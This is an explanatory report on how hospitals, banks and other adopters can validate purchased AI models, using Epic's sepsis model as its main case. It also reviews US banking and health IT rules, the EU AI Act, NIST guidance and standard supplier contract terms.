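The first version used antibiotics as an input. An order for antibiotics shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by reproducing that suspicion. Some of the decline may instead be due to the records containing less information early in a stay. Even so, an AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, so the model's predictions were not useful to the doctors at Michigan before they acted.

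### What improved in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Hospitals could now also retrain the model on their own patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

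| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share caught when those count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site and on every measure. On the same patients, the first version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right overall this time, but the AUC was slightly below that range at Michigan and well above it at MetroHealth. A new hospital could not have told from Epic's figures which of the two it would resemble.

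The last two rows of the table cover patients excluded from the main results. The model needs a blood count to produce a reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to 42%. A hospital that gets its blood counts back faster would exclude fewer patients.

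False alarms also remained a problem. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Epic's other models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, with over 2.3 million patients, to check whether the sepsis model was an exception.

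| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figures were higher in every row, though the difference for deterioration is trivial. Part of the gap for end-of-life care comes from the choice of patients. Two of the three outside studies covered only people with cancer and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 older adults and found 0.82, which is still below Epic's 0.89 but much closer to it.

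For a buyer, the variation between sites matters more than the average. At least 93% of the variation in each model's results could not be explained by chance. The first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, so a hospital that subtracted a tenth from the vendor's AUC to be safe could still be far off in either direction.

### Why the same model does better at one site than another

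The most obvious reason a model may perform differently at the adopter's site is that the patients are different. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This makes sense because very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it.

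If fewer of a hospital's patients have sepsis, a smaller share of the model's alerts will be right, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. With a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, about 13% of alerts are right if 7% of patients have sepsis, but only 4% if 2% do. In the four-site study, the model had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of the patients it flagged at MetroHealth had sepsis, because sepsis was much rarer there.

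The mix of patients can also make an AUC misleadingly high. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. It is fairly easy to give a person with a sprained ankle a lower score than a person with sepsis, so including such visits can raise the AUC without making the model more useful to the hospital.

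Inputs can differ even when the patients are similar, for example when radiology images come from different scanners. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from three types of device in a Swiss screening programme. One device's images got much lower scores than the others', even after the researchers adjusted for age and breast density (University of St.Gallen, *New Publication in Insights into Imaging*, 2026).

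A single threshold for all three devices flagged 18.6% of the mammograms, or about 4,200. Separate thresholds flagged 12.7%, about 1,300 fewer, and improved screening performance overall, but the product still did poorly on the device with the low scores. The data included only 130 cancers, so thresholds tuned to each device may partly fit chance features of a few dozen cases. Even so, a clinic that owns the device with the low scores would be foolish to rely on results from the other two.

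The definition of the outcome has a surprisingly large effect on a model's measured performance. Dutta's team kept the model, the patients and the scores the same, changed only the definition of sepsis, and got three different AUCs, any of which a supplier could truthfully advertise. Under the definition that the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94. The research definition that the hospitals had used to train the model gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, and the CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85.

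How a test defines one prediction matters just as much. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine. When they used the highest relevant score for each hospitalisation, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they tested each hour whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, though they also depend on the choice of an eight-hour window.

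Leakage, or information that gives away the answer, inflated the first version's results at Michigan. The second version seems less dependent on it. At the four health systems, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC didn't fall when the researchers excluded predictions made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it dropped to 0.75 when they excluded those made after an order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The teams filtered the data in different ways, so a hospital can't assume either result holds for its own patients.

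Finally, a threshold that works at one site can be badly wrong at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Patel and colleagues give the example of the end-of-life model, which, at a threshold of 45, identified 63% of the patients who died in a study of people with metastatic cancer but only 23% in the study of older adults.

### Planning a local test

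A hospital should write down the intended use and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The pass mark must specify how far ahead the warning must come, which definition of sepsis applies and whether predictions count after treatment has begun. Without these details, "at most ten alerts for each case of sepsis" is too vague. At the four health systems, it took 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the next 12 hours, and four to eight to catch one at any time during the stay, so all four would meet the limit only on the second count.

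The next step is to choose the cases. The simplest fair sample is every eligible patient over a continuous period, including those with missing data. The sample must include enough patients who have the condition. If 7% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 hospitalisations include about 70 cases, and a sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 cases, or 5,300 hospitalisations.

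Even a large random sample may contain few of the patients for whom an error would be most dangerous. Patients on drugs that suppress the immune system, for example, may have sepsis without a fever. The hospital can collect such cases from older records, but it should report the results on them separately, since including them would distort the average. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends similar stress tests for imaging, for example on scans badly distorted by metal implants.

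Someone who hasn't seen the model's scores then has to decide which patients had the condition. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) grades the quality of such labels, with expert review of each case in the top grade and unchecked billing codes in the bottom one.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can greatly distort test results when a condition is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the model flags all of them and nobody else. If the labels wrongly count 1% of the healthy patients as septic, they add about ten false cases, and a perfect model appears to miss a quarter of all sepsis. Two clinicians should therefore label at least a sample of the records independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Dutta's team checked its automated labels against 35 patient records,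 but even if all 35 labels were correct, the error rate could still be 8%.

The hospital should then break down the results by patient group. At Tufts, the AUC was 0.86 for both men and women, but results at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation differed greatly by age.

| Age | Sepsis cases caught | Patients without sepsis who set off an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 35% | 1% |
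| 34–69 | 59% | 9% |
| Over 69 | 67% | 32% |

Nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis set off an alert, while the model missed most of the younger patients with sepsis. The hospital could try a lower threshold for younger patients and a higher one for older patients, if it chooses the thresholds on one set of cases and confirms them on another. It would need more data first, because there were only 54 sepsis cases among the youngest patients.

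The test should also include any rule for muting alerts. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle's team simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A false alert soon after admission can mute a correct one a few hours later, when the patient is becoming septic.

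### Running the model beside current practice

If the model passes on old records, the hospital should then run a silent trial. The model processes live data, but staff don't see its output, so it can't affect care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay, covering 1,052 admissions to a children's heart service. The tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts also kept scores hidden from staff.

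Testing on live data can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. An old record may list a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later. A test on such records gives the model the result before it would have been available. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent stage to check for missing data, delays and patients the model wasn't designed for.

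A silent trial can also help a hospital configure the product. The chest X-ray project in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used its silent results to choose settings and prepare a safety case for the British health service.

How long the trial should last depends on how quickly cases turn up. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year, 3.3% of them with sepsis, sees about 330 cases a year and would need 13 months to collect 370. It might shorten the trial and accept a wider margin of error, but it should decide this at the start rather than stop when the results look good. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found large differences in how researchers run and report silent trials, and no formal guidance for them in healthcare.

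Hospitals can't always test a model silently. Those in the four-site study already relied on alerts from the first version and couldn't simply turn them off. They switched the live alerts to the second version and kept the first running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. However, live alerts can change the outcome the researchers are measuring. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The model would then appear to have predicted a case that it had partly created. The researchers found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

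### Releasing the model in stages

A silent trial can't show what staff will do with the alerts. Nurses who get 24 false alerts for every true one may stop reading them, and then even a correct alert has no effect. The hospital should therefore start with one or two wards and extend the model to others only if it meets targets set beforehand. Drawing lots for the order of the wards costs nothing and makes the comparison fairer, because the wards still waiting show what would have happened without the model. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* suggests that the director also favours validating the model first and then trying it live.

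*AI as an intervention* argues that evaluators should judge a medical model by its effect on patients' health, but one hospital can rarely measure a model's effect on deaths. Suppose that 10% of sepsis patients die and the model reduces this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients with the model and 13,500 without it. A hospital with 330 cases a year would need about 80 years to enroll that many.

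The hospital can measure other things within months, such as how soon patients with sepsis get antibiotics, how many alerts each nurse receives and how many alerts lead to action. It should also review every case of sepsis that the model missed. A count of correct alerts isn't enough, because if a nurse responds to an alert early enough, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the records will show a false alarm.

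Someone needs the authority to switch the model off and a list of results that would justify it. Hospitals have little research to guide them on this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found hardly any direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or retire models in practice.

### Testing a general language model

The same procedure works for a language model, but the adopter has to write the test as well as run it. A sepsis model produces one number, which a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. The dosing adviser from earlier sections writes a paragraph, so the hospital has to decide what counts as an error in it.

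The questions should come from the people who will use the adviser. The hospital could ask doctors to record the dosing questions they ask pharmacists over two months, leaving in the abbreviations and spelling mistakes and not filling in missing details. Some of those questions have no safe answer because the doctor left out the patient's weight, and the right response is to ask for it.

The scoring rule could have three levels: a dangerous error, a minor error and an acceptable answer. Two pharmacists should be able to apply it to the same 50 answers and mostly agree. If they don't, they should improve the rule before testing the model, because otherwise the score could depend on which pharmacist does the scoring. The rule also has to cover answers that give the right dose and then add a harmful suggestion.

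The hospital should keep the questions and answers private, and its contract should forbid the supplier to train on them. The hospital can also hold back a few hundred questions and use them only for the final decision. If staff revise the adviser's instructions after looking at its mistakes on the other questions, the held-back questions will show whether the adviser really improved.

Because a language model's answers vary, a single run may be misleading. Suppose one model always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, and another gets every question wrong one time in ten. Both score 90% on average, and only repeated runs can show which is which. Taking the majority of three answers would reduce the second model's error rate to about 3% but wouldn't help with the first.

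Repeating a question matters most when the question is rare and dangerous. If a model recommends a fatal dose in 5% of its answers to a certain question, one run has a 95% chance of missing this, and 20 runs have a 36% chance of all missing it. The extra runs don't add independent cases, but they make each case a harder test.

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many adopters use a second language model as an automated grader. The grader also needs to be tested. Pharmacists could write 100 answers with known dangerous errors, mix them with correct ones and count how many of the dangerous ones the grader catches. Checking a random sample of the answers the grader passed is less informative, because there may be only two or three dangerous ones among thousands.

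A failure-free test is also less convincing if the grader misses some errors. The hospital needed 2,995 cases without a dangerous error to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. It would need 3,328 cases if the grader misses 10% of dangerous errors, and 5,990 if the grader misses half. This assumes the misses are random, which is unlikely if the grader and the adviser share a base model.

These methods also apply in other fields. A railway company, for example, might want a language model to sort train drivers' reports of track faults into those that require stopping trains at once and those that can wait. If it has 40,000 old reports, 200 of which described faults that should have stopped traffic, it should label them by what the track inspectors found, not by what the dispatcher decided at the time. Otherwise it will repeat Epic's mistake and rely on a model that reproduces the dispatchers' decisions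 even when they were wrong.

A random sample of 1,000 reports would contain about five urgent ones, so the model could get 99% of the sample right and still miss most of the urgent reports. The company therefore also tests the model on all 200 urgent reports. Suppose the model marks 12 of them as able to wait, and nine of the 12 contain the words "rough ride", which drivers on this line use when they suspect a broken rail. No developer's benchmark would have included that phrase with that meaning. The company could send every report with those words straight to an engineer, but it would have to test the change on new reports, because it designed the rule to fit these nine. It could collect new reports by running the model alongside the dispatchers without showing them its output.

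### What validation costs and how small adopters can share it

Most of the cost is people's time. Labelling the 2,995 dosing questions takes one pharmacist about 250 hours, and having a second pharmacist check them independently doubles that. At an assumed $100 an hour, including overheads, the labels cost $50,000. Running the model five times on each question would cost about $300 at two cents per answer, so there is little reason to limit repeated runs.

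For a sepsis model, software can extract most of the labels from the records. Two clinicians might still each spend 15 minutes per record on 300 records, or 150 hours in total, and an analyst might need two months to collect the data and calculate the results. At the same hourly rate, this work would cost roughly another $50,000. Patel and colleagues advise health systems to budget for such studies and for continued monitoring before they adopt a model.

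A small hospital may have too few patients as well as too little money. Epic recommends retraining the second version of its sepsis model on at least 35,000 encounters, which a hospital with 7,000 a year would need five years to collect. The hospital could use the standard version instead. Tufts got an AUC of 0.86 without retraining, which is within the range that the four health systems got with retraining, although differences in patients and methods make the comparison rough.

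Hospitals can pool their results without sharing patient records. In the four-site study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own data and shared only the results. Ten small hospitals could do the same, with one writing the definitions and software for all of them. If each hospital has 40 sepsis cases and estimates a sensitivity of 60%, its margin of error is 15 percentage points. Pooling the results from all ten reduces the margin to about five points.

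The pooled figure can hide the model's failure at one hospital, so each member should still compare its own result with the group's. Forty cases are enough to detect a large difference. If the model catches 60% of cases across the group but only 12 of the 40 at one hospital, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and that hospital should stop relying on the group's figure until it finds the cause.

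Hospitals testing language models can share the questions and the scoring rule, and each can use some of what it saves to write questions about its own drugs, patients and abbreviations. But a shared test is more likely to leak, especially if each hospital sends it to a different online service. One trusted organisation could hold the questions and run the tests for all of them.

*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study in British breast screening that used an external quality assurance scheme to compare two versions of a commercial AI product with a large group of trained human readers. Such a scheme can test each new version once for many clinics. Its test sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and the study didn't examine how the AI would affect the readers' decisions. Each clinic would still have to check its own devices, thresholds and staff,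 but could use a much smaller test.

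## What regulators and contracts require of the adopter

Whether an adopter has to do any of this testing depends on its industry and country, and the rules are changing. American bank regulators still recommend that banks validate the models they buy, but since April 2026 they no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from that advice. The US health department requires vendors of medical record software to describe their predictive tools, but this requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers and on companies that build on their models, though those for high-risk products start in December 2027 at the earliest. Beyond these rules, an adopter has only the rights in its contract.

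### Models that banks buy from vendors

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the losses that a faulty or misused model can cause. It is known among bankers as SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that announced it. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and a third bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced it with SR 26-2. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the old and new guidance.

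| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No limit at first; the FDIC later generally exempted banks below $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks above $30 billion |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Models from vendors | Get development evidence from the vendor, validate independently, plan for disruptions | Understand the model, validate it and monitor its results |
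| Consequence of ignoring it | Formally none, but unclear in practice | No criticism for that alone |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned, because the text is older | Excluded |

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls validation of vendor products "by internal or outside parties" an important part of managing the risk. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods that a bank would have for its own models, but they apply the same principles to vendor products. As sound practice, the bank should learn what it can about the model's design and data, and keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

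A bank can compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes without the vendor's code. Suppose a bought model predicts a 3% chance of default for each of 2,000 borrowers. About 60 should default, and if their defaults are independent, chance alone would rarely push the number above 75. If 95 default, either the model is wrong or something such as a recession has affected many borrowers at once, and the bank has to find out which.

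The reference to outside parties lets a bank hire a consultant or share the work with other banks. It is less clear whether the bank could accept a report the vendor commissioned. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. A consultant the vendor chose and paid might not meet that standard. The report would also be about the model in general, so the bank would still have to check whether the model suits its own borrowers.

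SR 26-2 also asks banks to consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A bank with products from five vendors should therefore find out whether any of those products share a base model.

Supervisors may still act against a bank that ignores all this if its poor management of models results in unsafe practices. But they would have to identify the unsafe practice itself, and a missing validation report isn't enough.

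### The argument over generative AI in banks

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their general risk management for it. According to an article in the trade publication Risk.net, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks had already avoided validating Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant built on OpenAI's technology, by classifying it as a productivity tool instead of a model.

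The head of AI at a large bank told Risk.net that nobody can validate a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on. But Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating such tools by default before regulators withdrew SR 11-7. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, argues that banks should treat both the AI system and each application built on it as models and validate them before use. He says his advice draws on live testing, but he hasn't published the results, for confidentiality reasons.

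The disagreement is partly about what a bank would be validating. A bank can't show that Copilot is fit for everything employees might type into it, but it can test whether Copilot summarises loan files well enough by running 300 old files through it several times each and having credit officers count the debts it leaves out. Sharma agrees that such validation can't be exhaustive, and he also wants human review and a library of approved prompts. The library also makes testing easier because it restricts an open-ended assistant to a limited number of uses.

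Risk.net expects regulators to write separate guidance for generative AI eventually, because SR 11-7 grew out of practices that banks had already developed. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". A bank that relies on the exclusion should follow that process. If regulators adopt the most careful banks' practices, that bank may have to validate dozens of tools that its staff have come to depend on.

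### The label on hospitals' predictive tools

US rules for hospitals dealt with disclosure, not validation. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies medical record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

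Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required vendors of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. These include who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how it was validated, how well it performs and who will maintain it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists only 13 for simpler tools based on published medical evidence.

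According to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, the duty covered every predictive tool a vendor supplied as part of its certified product, including tools another company had developed. It didn't cover a tool that a hospital bought separately from a company without certified software.

The label was still evidence supplied by the vendor, who had to describe the tool's validation but didn't have to show that it was accurate at any particular hospital. The vendor could also state that no information on outside validation was available. A label on the first version of Epic's sepsis model could have truthfully given Epic's own AUC. If Epic had also explained on the label that it identified sepsis from billing codes, a careful reader might have seen why the model would not match that figure on the ward.

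### Why the requirement is ending

ONC issued a rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. From 28 December 2026, one revision removes the source attributes for predictive tools and the vendor's duty to manage the tools' risks.

The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, lists four reasons ONC gave for proposing the rule: clinicians lack the time or training to use the information, the expected benefits had not appeared, other health care technology companies face no such requirement, and removing it would encourage innovation. ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute. Nonalgorithmic reports that the final rule also leaves the safety of algorithms to the FDA and to a federal rule against discrimination.

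ONC may well be right about clinicians, since a nurse responding to an alert won't stop to read about training data. But most of the public comments on this point opposed the removal, and some commenters replied that the label is mainly for the people who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software. The lack of evidence that anyone used the label is also weak support for ONC's case, because nobody had to publish usage figures and the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed the removal in December 2025.

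The evidence on the other side also has gaps. California's inquiry into hospital algorithms, which began in 2022, found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased and had little insight into how the tools worked. This shows a need for information, but not that the label helped, because the inquiry began before the label existed. California also cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition promotes model cards, and its members are more likely than most to favour them.

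Cost is the hardest part to judge. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, but this covers the whole rule, most of which does not concern AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of health record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the label.

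ONC had also planned to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. A rural hospital that can't negotiate for security features probably can't negotiate for validation data either.

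### What hospitals can still ask for

Until 28 December, a hospital can view and save the source attributes of every predictive tool in its record software. If a vendor later describes a model differently, the hospital can at least compare the new description with the saved copy.

After that, whether hospitals get these documents depends largely on the vendor. Epic has promised to keep supplying them voluntarily, according to *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026). That promise matters because so many American hospitals use Epic's software, but Epic can withdraw it, and smaller developers have made no such commitment. Nonalgorithmic suggests requiring the 31 attributes by contract, again at every update. A hospital doesn't need to write its own list, because the vendor has already had to produce this information once.

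The federal nondiscrimination rule still requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out which decision-support tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had promoted the source attributes partly as a way to help hospitals comply with that rule. From January 2027, a hospital may have to ask a vendor for information that the hospital needs to comply with the law but the vendor no longer has to provide.

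A hospital can get some of the missing information from its own records of how often staff overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved, or about 58%, a rate that can be calculated without the vendor's training data.

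### What the EU requires along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of an AI system develops it, or has someone develop it, and markets or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a bank buys a finished credit-scoring product, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The developer of a general-purpose model inside an AI system has separate duties.

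Article 53 governs what developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The information must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, though the developer may protect trade secrets. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

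- the tasks the model is meant for, the systems it can be built into and the uses the developer allows
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the types of input and output it handles, and their maximum size
- the software, tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected them

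Annex XII doesn't mention test results. The developer has to record its evaluation results in separate technical documentation, which regulators can request but other companies can't. A company could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without those results. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to provide necessary further information on request, normally within 14 days. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

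The duties are stricter for high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness, sort emergency calls or screen job applicants. Before sale, the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 25, the provider and any company that supplies a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply.

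An adopter can become a provider without intending to. If a city's emergency service uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank incoming calls, it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 makes it responsible as the provider. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough to rule them out, and the city would then have a provider's duties without a right to the original provider's help.

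Under the EU AI Act, the provider must show that a high-risk system conforms to the law. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own product. Some biometric systems are exceptions, as are products such as medical devices, which may already need an outside assessment under other laws. A CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU rules, on a credit-scoring system is therefore usually based on a first-party assessment. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require the deployer to validate the system on its own cases.

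The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an adopter should ask when the supplier first sold the product.

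| | US banks | US hospitals | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier must disclose | Nothing under the guidance | From 28 December 2026, no set list for predictive tools | Annex XII information; accuracy and instructions for high-risk systems |
| Who should show that the system is fit for use | The bank, with outside help if it wants | Nobody, unless the tool is a medical device | The provider of the high-risk system |
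| What the user must do | Nothing specific; validation is sound practice | Make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, report incidents |

### NIST's voluntary guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, offers guidance for any industry in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. NIST recommends policies that address the risks of third-party software and data, backup plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and regular monitoring of pretrained models as part of maintaining the systems built on them. It also recommends assessments by people who did not develop the system.

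A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists the supply chain as one of 12 main risks. It suggests checking vendors before buying, writing quality standards into contracts and preparing for incidents that start with a supplier.

The guidance specifies neither a number of test cases nor a pass mark, so a hospital could follow every recommendation and still approve its dosing adviser after testing it on only 50 questions. A supplier that says it "aligns with the NIST framework" is describing its procedures, and the hospital should still ask how often the model recommends a dangerous dose.

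### What standard contracts offer

Large suppliers mostly sell on standard terms. The examples in this table date from 2025, and suppliers revise their terms often, so an adopter should save the version it accepted.

| Subject | Example of a standard term | What a hospital could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Many AI services ban attempts to get around their safeguards | Written permission to test safeguards on its own account |
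| Publishing results | Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services allow it if others can repeat the test and the supplier may test the customer's products in return; Oracle requires consent | A right to share results with regulators and other hospitals |
| Supplier's test results | Usually only what the supplier has published | Results by patient group, with the exact configuration and any failed tests |
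| Changes | Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a released model | Longer notice, which also covers filters and serving software |
| Incidents | Suppliers promise notice of data breaches | Notice of dangerous errors that other customers report |
| Liability | OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit it to the fees of the past 12 months | A higher limit for harm from faults the supplier knew about and concealed |

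Google's and Amazon's terms on publishing test results are fairly generous to a hospital, because it has no software product for them to test. But the terms require that others be able to repeat the test, which may conflict with keeping the test questions private. The hospital could publish the method and a sample of the questions, though it should first get the supplier to agree that this is enough.

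If a hospital needs two months to validate a new model, 60 days' notice before the old one is withdrawn would be just enough, provided the new model passes. If it fails, the hospital will have no approved model after the withdrawal. Notice of 120 days would leave time for a second attempt.

The limit on a supplier's liability can be very low. At two cents per answer, the hospital's 20,000 dosing questions a year cost $400. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $400 from it, even if a wrong dose leads to a $1 million claim. Large AI suppliers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that protection doesn't cover injuries caused by wrong answers. The hospital should therefore ask its insurer whether its policy covers errors by an AI model.

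A contract between the hospital and the supplier doesn't bind an injured patient. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules under which software counts as a product. A person injured by defective software will be able to claim from its manufacturer and, in some cases, from the maker of a defective component. Neither can exclude that liability by contract. This gives suppliers a reason to care about errors, but it doesn't help the hospital find them before someone is injured.

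Notice of other customers' incidents is probably the most valuable term missing from standard contracts. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI adviser and one discovers that it confuses two drugs with similar names. A clause requiring notice could alert the other 99 within days, when each might otherwise have to discover the fault with its own patients. The EU's rules will only partly fill this gap, because they require a provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to every customer.

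A small hospital can't make a large supplier rewrite its contract, but a purchasing group of 200 hospitals has a better chance. The group can limit its demands to notice of changes, incident reports and the right to share test results. These cost the supplier much less than accepting unlimited liability.

### What nobody owes the user of a free model

An adopter that downloads free weights gets the broadest testing rights. It can run any test, usually publish the results, and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it gets no promises about the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using them. DeepSeek's R1 uses the MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose.

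Nobody has to warn such an adopter about faults or compensate it for errors, and EU law adds little protection. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the Annex XII duties if they publish the weights and basic information about the architecture and use, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Article 25's duty to sign a written agreement exempts most free components but not general-purpose models. It is hard to see how that duty would work in practice when the developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model.

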